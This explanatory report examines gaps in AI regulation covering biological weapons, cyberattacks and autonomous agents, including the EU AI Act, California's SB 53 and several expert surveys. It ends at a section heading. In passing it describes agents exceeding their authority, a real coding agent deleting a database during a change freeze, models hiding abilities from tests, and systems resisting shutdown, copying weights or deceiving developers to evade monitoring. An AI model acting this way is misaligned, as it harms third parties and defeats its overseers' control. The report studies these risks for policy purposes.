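# Gaps in the Regulation of AI Risks from Biology, Cyber Operations and Autonomous Agents

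## What it means for a risk to be partly regulated

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, government orders and company promises that govern how people build, release and use AI systems. Much of it covers everyday matters such as privacy and discrimination. A newer part covers the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer for a user. Legislators and developers now name three dangers from these systems: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI agents that act without authorisation.

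A law can address a danger and still leave most of it unregulated, for example by binding only a handful of companies or by requiring only a document from them. A regulatory gap is a harm for which existing rules fail on at least one of four points: whom they bind (coverage), what they require (duty), who checks compliance (verification) and what follows a breach (consequence). A risk is partly regulated when the rules are adequate on some of these points and fail on others.

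### Misuse and unauthorised action

The biological worry is that an AI system will help someone make or spread a disease agent. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into a government building beside the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, according to a commentary from RAND, an American research organisation. Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe, along with ideas about weather and targets. This is limited evidence because Casagrande is a specialist, and his demonstration doesn't show what a person without his training could do with the same answers.

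Cyber operations raise a similar worry. An offensive cyber operation enters, disrupts or takes data from a computer system without its owner's permission. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.

Both examples are misuse, in which a person chooses the harm and the AI system helps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who bears responsibility for them, notes that the system may work exactly as its designers intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats an assisted person's capability as a function of their own skill, the AI's capability and their outside access, which in biology would include laboratory supplies. The function is not quantified, and it allows for help that makes no difference. It is still useful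 for thinking about law, because a rule for AI developers acts on only one of the inputs, the AI's capability.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, without a person approving each step. Such a system can cause harm even when nobody intends it. The known failures listed in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) include a small case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to another company's tool. This was an unauthorised action, meaning one that goes beyond what the agent's developer, its user or the owner of an affected system permitted.

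Researchers often divide such cases by what the system knew. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that harm would follow. For example, an agent running a power grid might unknowingly overload a line that needed maintenance. They concede that they define knowing very broadly. The distinction is hard for a regulator to apply, because an outsider can hardly establish what a model knew. Whether an action was permitted is easier to establish, because instructions, contracts and access settings usually record it. The term "unauthorised action" therefore covers both misalignment and mistakes.

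The term overlaps slightly with misuse. If a thief orders an agent to break into a bank's network, the agent does something the bank never permitted, but this is still misuse because a person chose the target and the agent followed the order. When no person chose the action, there is no good answer to who intended it.

Some events belong to two risk areas. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skill on a practice server, and the agent escapes the test network and breaks into a stranger's computer. This is both a cyber intrusion and an unauthorised action by an agent, since the developer asked only for an attack on the practice server. Bengio and colleagues place cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, and this event would not fit neatly into either category. Shah and colleagues expect many real scenarios to be mixtures of this sort.

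The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters to legislators because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, which involves vetting users, monitoring requests and guarding the model against theft. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach. A law that requires developers to check their customers' identities would do nothing about a misaligned agent in the developer's own test.

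### Frontier models, open weights and thresholds

Most rules on these dangers concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The models that fit this definition change every few months, which makes it hard to write into a statute, so legislators have mostly set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that such a threshold stays fixed while training computation at the frontier has doubled about every six months. At that rate, computation grows tenfold, the difference between the EU and US thresholds, in about 20 months.

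A deeper objection is that training computation measures cost and predicts danger only loosely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the state, notes that the figure leaves out how widely people use a model, and that developers have been shifting computation from training to the moment of use. It recommends computation at most as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts the criticism but defends the measure because, until governments have agencies able to evaluate risk well, cost and computation may be the only workable stand-ins for risk. This defence is strongest for light duties such as registration, where a badly placed threshold does little harm, and weaker for a rule that would stop a company from releasing a model.

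An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. This helps researchers and smaller companies, who could not afford to train a leading model themselves. But Bengio and colleagues explain that users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model, that nobody can monitor what users do on their own machines, and that developers cannot recall the weights after release. A company can fulfil a duty to watch for misuse on a service it runs, but it can do little to fulfil that duty once the model is on thousands of private computers.

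Biology and cyber operations also share the problem of dual use, meaning that the same ability serves legitimate and harmful purposes. A system that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. Advice on a failed virology experiment may help a vaccine laboratory or someone who intends harm. A rule that forbids the ability would also take it away from defenders.

Partly for this reason, developers and some legislators have turned to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's safety framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Capability thresholds are based on the dangerous ability itself rather than on the amount of computation used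 in training, but current tests measure that ability poorly. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that it would. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

### Four questions to ask of a rule

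The four questions adapt a scheme from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who argued in *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that every regulation consists of a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. His target corresponds to coverage and his command to duty. Verification needs its own question because a regulator may have the power to fine a company but no way to learn that it broke the rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) codes AI rules with a comparable scheme, recording who bears the obligation in each provision and how compliance is verified, for example through audit rights, complaints or whistleblowing.

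This is a stricter test than counting how often governments mention a risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures how often and how substantively 684 federal documents address each of 24 risks. That is a good guide to official attention, but a document can discuss a risk at length without imposing binding requirements on anyone.

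Legal force needs to be considered before any of the four. A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority or court can enforce, whereas a voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government that no authority can enforce as such. For instance, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, and no statute compels a developer to take part. Voluntary promises affect conduct unevenly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier AI commitments which found that companies had fulfilled some and neglected others. Some measures are hybrids, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose whether to sign but which guides them in meeting binding duties.

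A gap in AI law is also not always a gap in the law as a whole. Statutes on fraud, hacking or dangerous goods may apply whether or not anyone used AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises governments to review such existing powers before creating new ones. The four questions apply to old statutes as well as new ones.

### A safety-plan law, worked through

Suppose a country passes a binding law that names three AI risks: that a company's models help someone make a biological weapon, that they help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that its agents act without authorisation. Any company that develops AI models and earned more than $1 billion last year must publish an annual plan for managing these risks. A company that fails to publish one pays a fine of $1 million.

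A risk can be partly regulated because the law covers only some of the organisations that could cause it. Four organisations in this country develop AI. A large laboratory has $30 billion in revenue. A start-up of sixty people earns $40 million and has released a powerful open-weight model. A university group with no revenue has built a model that designs proteins, and a bank that earns $20 billion has trained a small chatbot to answer questions about mortgages. The law binds the laboratory and the bank but not the start-up or the university group.

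*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against this result. Small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a test based on company size may draw in established firms that are only experimenting with AI. Revenue has the advantage that a company knows it before releasing a model and outsiders can check it, which is not true of most measures of danger. It would suit a law meant to spare young companies paperwork, but for a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities, the California working group would look to results from tests of those abilities.

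The laboratory's duty is to publish a plan. Specialists call this management-based regulation, and The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* illustrates it with a rule that food processors assess the hazards in their own operations and write plans to reduce them. The approach makes sense where officials know less than the firm about what would work, but it lets the firm decide how much precaution is enough. The laboratory complies if it writes that it tests every model for the three risks and that senior managers review the results before release. The law does not require it to say which result would stop a release, or to follow the plan once published. Legislators could instead have required a particular safeguard, such as vetting the customers of the most capable models, or set an outcome that every model must meet. They could also have made developers pay for harm when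 it occurs and let them choose their own precautions.

When a law requires an AI laboratory to publish a safety plan but not to follow it, a civil servant can easily confirm that the plan is on the laboratory's website. Checking whether the laboratory follows the plan would require access to models and test records, which the law does not grant. Independent researchers might try from outside, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research and threaten those who attempt it with a ban or legal action. Employees who reveal that the laboratory ignored its plan may have no protection, because many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking and the laboratory may not have broken any law.

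**Consequence.** The fine is a fixed sum, the same for a company that publishes one day late as for one that never publishes. Coglianese contrasts such penalties with incremental ones, such as a tax on each unit of pollution, which rise with the size of the violation. For the laboratory, $1 million is about 0.003 per cent of annual revenue. The trigger matters more than the amount, because a company is fined only for failing to publish.

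Each of the three dangers could occur without the developer breaking this law. If a man downloads the start-up's model, removes its safeguards and uses it to plan the release of a pathogen, the police may arrest him under older laws, but the start-up has no duty under this one. If a criminal gang uses the laboratory's model to break into a hospital's network, the laboratory has no further duty because it has published its plan. If one of the laboratory's own agents breaks into a stranger's server during an internal test, the managers need not have reviewed the agent yet, because their review is only due before release. The ministry may never hear of the break-in, because the law does not require anyone to report it.

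## Why biology, cyber operations and autonomous agents are singled out

Legislators have limited time and expertise for dealing with the many possible harms from AI. People who put biological weapons, cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by agents first, as a White House task force has done, usually make four claims: the possible harm is very large, the capabilities behind it are rising fast, no sector's regulator is responsible for it, and existing rules fail on coverage, duty, verification or consequence. There is evidence for each claim, but some are also true of other AI risks, and a claim that is true of almost every risk is not a reason to put these three first.

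### How large the harm could be

Estimates of the harm rest on expert judgement because nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 participants rated 24 AI risks. Their list of the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm within five years begins with dangerous capabilities, followed by competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release unsafe systems to avoid falling behind. That pressure could worsen the dangers from biology, cyber operations and agents, but a rule about any of the three would not remove it.

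More detailed figures appear in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government from a charity that favours an Australian AI act. The charity surveyed 64 experts in fields such as AI, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats:

- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** models help more people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and other weapons.
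- **Open-weight misuse:** people strip the safeguards from a downloadable model and use it for harm.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently pursues a goal that its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority.
- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent pursues the intended goal incompetently, for instance by inventing test results.
- **Loss of control:** a system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself.

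The table gives the percentage of experts who held each view. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55 per cent, "moderate" harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic damage, and "high impact" starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

| Threat | Government measures are inadequate | Moderate or greater harm is likely within five years | Impact would be high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
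| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts made access to dangerous capabilities their top priority, although they expected the worst outcomes from the threats they thought least likely. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), a summary by the study's authors, gives a combined estimate of a 40 to 50 per cent chance that access to dangerous capabilities will cause at least moderate harm within five years. If it happened, the experts expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage each year in Australia alone. The chance for loss of control was 10 to 20 per cent, but the typical expert put the toll above 1,000 deaths.

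Whether to rank risks by severity or by likelihood depends on numbers that nobody can check. A 10 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths means an expected toll of 100, while a 55 per cent chance of 40 deaths means 22, so on those figures the rare catastrophe deserves more attention. If its true probability were 1 per cent, its expected toll would fall to 10 and the order would reverse. Experts have little experience to help them tell a 10 per cent chance of an unprecedented event from a 1 per cent chance.

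The survey also understates one of the three dangers, unauthorised action by AI agents. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes. Good Ancestors classifies this as an unreliable action, but nobody had permitted the deletion, so it was also unauthorised in the broader sense that includes mistakes. Some of the harm that 71 per cent of the experts thought likely from unreliable agents should therefore be counted as harm from unauthorised action.

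The choice of these three areas must depend on how AI changes the danger and who is already responsible for it, as well as on severity. Nuclear weapons could kill more people than most cyberattacks, and researchers study AI's effect on nuclear stability too, yet the list omits nuclear risk.

### How fast capability is rising

The Federation of American Scientists is a US think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. Its report *Converging Risks* (2026) was written with funding from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. According to the report, by May 2026 leading AI systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific literature and help users plan multi-step tasks, though their performance was uneven.

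The main objection to claims of rapid progress is that many of them rest on benchmarks, standard tests that can overstate a model's abilities. Passing a law school entrance exam does not show that a model can practise law. The Federation of American Scientists similarly points out that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone carry out harmful laboratory work. Systems also succeed at one task and then fail at a nearly identical one. But low scores can mislead too, because some dangers appear only when a motivated person uses the model or connects it to other tools.

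Evidence that AI systems often fail is more reassuring about biology than about cyberattacks, and it offers little reassurance about agents. Someone working with pathogens loses materials and time with each failed attempt, and may not know why it failed. An intruder can easily have a system attempt a break-in many times and needs only one success. When an agent has access to a company's files, its unreliability is itself a cause of harm.

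The speed of AI development matters because laws take time to pass. Hung and colleagues, who compared US federal documents with expert judgements, found that several of the enacted measures took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. The comparison is loose, because the 664-day measure concerned a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, which legislators had little reason to treat as urgent, and GPT-5.1 was an update to an existing model. A legislature can pass an emergency measure much faster, but it must first agree that there is an emergency, and the unreliable tests make that harder.

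### Harm that no sector regulator handles

In Australia, separate agencies regulate medical devices and aviation. Each can deal with AI in its own field, but neither is responsible for a general-purpose model that can both answer questions about pathogens and write attack code. According to Australian authors cited in The Strategist, existing regulators have most AI risks under control, except national-security risks from general-purpose models.

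In the Australians for AI Safety press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Greg Sadler, the study's lead author, notes that some risks come from inside a model that only its developer built. He says that making the businesses that use such a model responsible would be like telling people to install their own airbags. This is the stronger argument for new duties on developers, because it depends on who can prevent the harm and would hold even if every sector had a capable regulator.

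Governments have long handled weapons of mass destruction through specialised bodies and treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. These suited dangers that were fairly well understood and physically confined. The Federation of American Scientists argues that, with AI, risks now cross the boundaries between such institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* similarly argues for considering biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks together, because AI can amplify each of them.

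The Australian government has taken the opposite view. According to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the government's National AI Plan says existing frameworks "can apply to AI and other emerging technologies". This is partly right, since older laws on hacking still apply, but they bind the hacker and do not require a developer to test a model before releasing it. The plan also sets up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million. *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, reports that the institute can monitor harms and give advice but has no statutory powers, leaving enforcement to existing regulators. If the institute finds a danger that no regulator covers, it can do little more than report it.

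Many other AI harms also cross sector boundaries, which is a difficulty for this part of the argument. Hung and colleagues observe that most socioeconomic risks, such as inequality and worse jobs, cut across many sectors and also get little attention in federal documents. If the lack of a single responsible regulator is a reason to legislate on biology, cyber operations and agents, it is equally a reason to legislate on the labour market.

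### What the coverage studies measured

Researchers have tried to test the claim that existing rules are inadequate by counting what official documents cover. Hung and colleagues took their 684 documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, orders and other texts that directly address AI. All had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of the 24 risks, Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each document as ignoring the risk, mentioning it briefly or setting out governance measures in detail, which usually took at least a paragraph.

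This scheme groups weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm into one category, which 112 documents mention and 48 of those cover in detail. AI systems with dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents, 40 of which cover them in detail. Only nine documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, and only one covers them in detail.

The figure of 112 may be wrong. The paper's appendix gives the fraud category a description of weapons and cyberattacks, and the weapons category a description of fraud. Good Ancestors, which uses the same MIT classification of risks, gives cyberattacks the category number that Hung and colleagues give fraud. If the names are swapped in the US paper, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, 62 of them in detail. Even 160 is less than a quarter of the total.

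Neither figure isolates biology, because the category combines biological weapons with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. A bill about military drones could count towards it. The underlying project chose Claude to classify the documents after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. Its counts include bills that never became law, and they give a minor provision the same weight as a major executive order. They leave out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Hung and colleagues say that a low count does not show that a risk lacks adequate rules.

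A writer on an online forum made a broader comparison that covered company policies and international declarations as well as laws. The writer personally scored 21 instruments, including the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's safety policy, against 29 types of risk. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention, 2 specific provisions and 3 provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When the writer grouped the risks into eight broad areas, only 2 per cent of the combinations of instrument and area reached the top score.

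The average makes coverage look worse than it is because it penalises specialisation, which is normal in legislation. If a country had 29 laws, each dealing thoroughly with a different risk and ignoring the rest, every risk would have an enforceable law, but the average score would be about 0.1. The scarcity of enforcement is more informative, although it too reflects one person's judgement about a sample that person chose. Several instruments in the sample were voluntary and could never have scored a 3.

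The Australian survey comes closer to measuring whether rules work, because its experts judged directly whether government measures were adequate. For every threat, at least 78 per cent found them inadequate. But respondents did not have to say whether the problem lay in coverage, duty, verification or consequence, and they answered in 2025, before the government published its plan. The study is also not fully independent of the American research, because Alexander Saeri, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, contributed to it and co-wrote both the Delphi study and the comparison of federal documents.

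### Whether these are the least regulated risks

None of the studies shows that biology, cyber operations and agents are the three least regulated areas of AI. The Australian survey could not have shown this, because it covered only five threats chosen by its organisers and included no ordinary harm, such as discrimination, for comparison. The American figures suggest that biology and cyberattacks are not among the least regulated areas. Dangerous capabilities rank ninth of the 24 risks by number of documents, and weapons and cyberattacks rank tenth, or seventh if the names are the wrong way round. Documents that mention weapons and cyberattacks also cover them in detail more often than is the case for most other risks. By comparison, environmental harm appears in 38 documents, two of which cover it in detail, and the declining value of human work appears in 16, none of which covers it in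 detail.

There is a stronger case that autonomous agents are neglected. Multi-agent risks rank second to last in coverage, ahead only of the welfare of AI systems, which no document mentions. But that category covers only part of the danger, because a single agent can exceed its authority without interacting with another. The category for AI that acts against human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users, is a closer match. It appears in 38 documents, ten of which cover it in detail. The forum writer likewise found that autonomous agents did not fit any of the 29 types of risk, and took this as a sign that existing instruments had not yet recognised them as a separate problem.

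Finance is the clearest challenge to the choice of priorities. The Delphi experts gave finance and insurance a median vulnerability rating of 5 out of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention the sector. To calculate the gap for each risk, Hung and colleagues converted the vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. A rating of 5 with a share of 30 per cent, for instance, gives a gap of 0.7. Finance had the largest total gap across all the risks. Health care also did poorly once they took the level of detail into account.

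These gaps only show how the sectors rank against each other, because vulnerability and document counts are different kinds of quantity and the method produces a positive gap for most sectors whatever governments do. The archive also mostly leaves out the extensive general regulation that applies to banks. General laws on hacking and dangerous pathogens are missing for the same reason, so a critic who dismisses the gap in finance on this ground in order to put the other three areas first should be equally cautious about a gap in biology or cyber operations.

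Finance and cyberattacks also overlap as categories of risk, because finance is a sector where harm occurs and a cyberattack is a way of causing it. A gang that uses AI to empty bank accounts belongs in both. A rule that kept attack capabilities from criminals would protect banks, hospitals and power companies, but it would not stop a lender's model from wrongly refusing loans.

The stronger reason for starting with the three areas is therefore that their worst outcomes are severe, hard to reverse and largely beyond the control of the people they would hurt. Neglect is a weak reason, because most AI risks fail at least one of the four tests of a rule, so failing one is not grounds for putting a risk first.

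### Three outlooks on AI

The weight to put on the worst outcomes depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists sorts the policy debate into three outlooks, which it calls "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power". They differ on how capable AI will become and who or what could cause harm.

People who hold the mirage view think that AI is overhyped and that its present limits will last. They compare it with cryptocurrencies and with earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. They see humans as the only actors, including the investors and companies that promote the technology. They worry that an investment bubble will waste money and that talk of future catastrophe will distract governments from fraud, bias, exploited workers and systems that do not work. On this view, the three areas are mostly the wrong priorities. An agent with access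 to important files could still do damage, but their remedy would be to stop buying agents that do not work.

People who hold the normal technology view think AI, like electricity, is powerful but slow to change society because organisations must rebuild themselves around it. They focus on the people and institutions using AI, and expect trouble when users trust a system too much or install it where it doesn't work well. They consider biology and cyber operations serious concerns because they expect AI to extend what people with limited technical skill can do. Their remedies are mostly for the institutions that use AI or face attack, such as training staff and strengthening defences. They have more reason to ask who installed an agent and how it is supervised than to regard it as an adversary.

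On the autonomous power view, current systems may lead within years to ones far more capable than people. These systems could act independently, and might seek resources or resist being switched off because either would help with almost any goal. Loss of control then matters more than misuse, and even a small chance that it would cause human extinction could justify making its prevention a top priority. Agents would come first among the three areas, but biology and cyber operations would still matter, partly because an uncontrolled system might use the same capabilities.

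The outlooks lead to different policies even on the same danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) applies them to cyberattacks. Those who see hype think the concern is overrated. Those who see a normal technology expect defensive systems to spread over the next couple of decades and make the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence fear highly sophisticated attacks will soon be beyond human control, and think only a revolutionary approach to regulation would be enough.

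Some measures make sense on all three views. The Federation of American Scientists names better testing, more openness about what models can do, and government staff who can assess developers' claims. A sceptic would use the tests to expose exaggeration, and someone worried about superintelligence would use them as a warning. The views conflict over measures with serious downsides, such as blocking the release of a model. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late if the danger is real, because a released open-weight model cannot be recalled, but blocking a model that poses no such danger withholds a useful product for no benefit.

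## What laws and voluntary agreements require of AI developers

The rules for frontier developers differ most in what they require a company to do. Duties to publish documents and report incidents keep outsiders and authorities informed, but only a duty to prevent harm requires the company to make it less likely. The European Union imposes all three duties. Three American states require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report some incidents, but let the companies decide most of what the plans contain. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, while China inspects public AI services before launch, mostly for the content they produce.

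### The European Union's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their harmful effects could spread widely through the EU's market and society. The Act presumes that any model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has a great many users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. The Act therefore uses computation as a first filter, much as the California working group recommended. Releasing the weights for free does not exempt a model in this category.

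Providers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The duty to mitigate requires prevention, but the Act's articles do not specify how much mitigation is enough, and they do not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Those risks appear only as examples in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duty.

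The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which levels it would accept. It then tests each model against those levels and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, and in most cases must also let independent evaluators test the model.

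The code sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. It has ten days if someone has died. An agent's break-in at another company could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt, provided the breach was serious.

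The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own level of acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge it. Signing is also voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. But a company that refuses the code must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For the imaginary laboratory with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with the $1 million fine in the safety-plan law.

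On paper, the EU does well on all four questions, but its rules have two important limits. First, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Second, the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. A recital excludes models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The code asks signatories to assess risks before release, but a company that never released its most capable model and used it only for its own research could argue that the Act did not apply.

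### What California counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, became the template for later state laws. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training) by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any such developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based.

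A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations is thus subject to the EU's presumption but not covered by the California statute, however dangerous it is. The California statute also usually doesn't cover a company that modifies someone else's open-weight model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

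California's legislators knew that their threshold would miss some dangerous models. They included a finding in the statute that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year but cannot make the changes itself.

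The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
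- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute covers all three dangers, but unevenly. In biology, it covers help given to a person, except for information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This exception is sensible for textbook facts, but it is harder to apply when each fact is in a published paper and the model's contribution is to select the right ones and explain why an experiment failed.

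The definition is much narrower for cyberattacks. It covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a hospital seems to fall outside it if gang members direct the model step by step. This is odd, because the legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic dangers. The single-incident rule narrows the definition further. A hundred separate break-ins that each caused $20 million in damage would total $2 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold.

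### What California developers must report

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Unlike the company in the imaginary safety-plan law, it must also comply with that framework. The statute lists ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses, the security of its unreleased weights and the review of safeguards before release. It sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that honestly describes weak safeguards and applies them has met this duty.

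With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The company sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California's rules on internal use are clearer than the EU's, because a company can't avoid them by not releasing a model.

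The duty to report incidents is narrow. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the statute recognises only four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and those risks are defined by the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

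If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state unless somebody was hurt. Nor would the developer have to report an agent that escaped a test network and broke into a stranger's computer, unless somebody was hurt or the agent deceived its developer in the way described. A report made after an injury is of little use for preventing it. The thresholds spare officials many trivial reports, but they also exclude most of the near misses from which a regulator could learn.

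No one routinely checks whether developers comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required annual audits by outside firms starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

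The whistleblower rules partly make up for this. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the authorities a reasonable belief that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. An engineer on another team who noticed the problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

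Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company that trained a frontier model but had less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for violating these requirements.

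### Audits in Illinois and a ban that New York dropped

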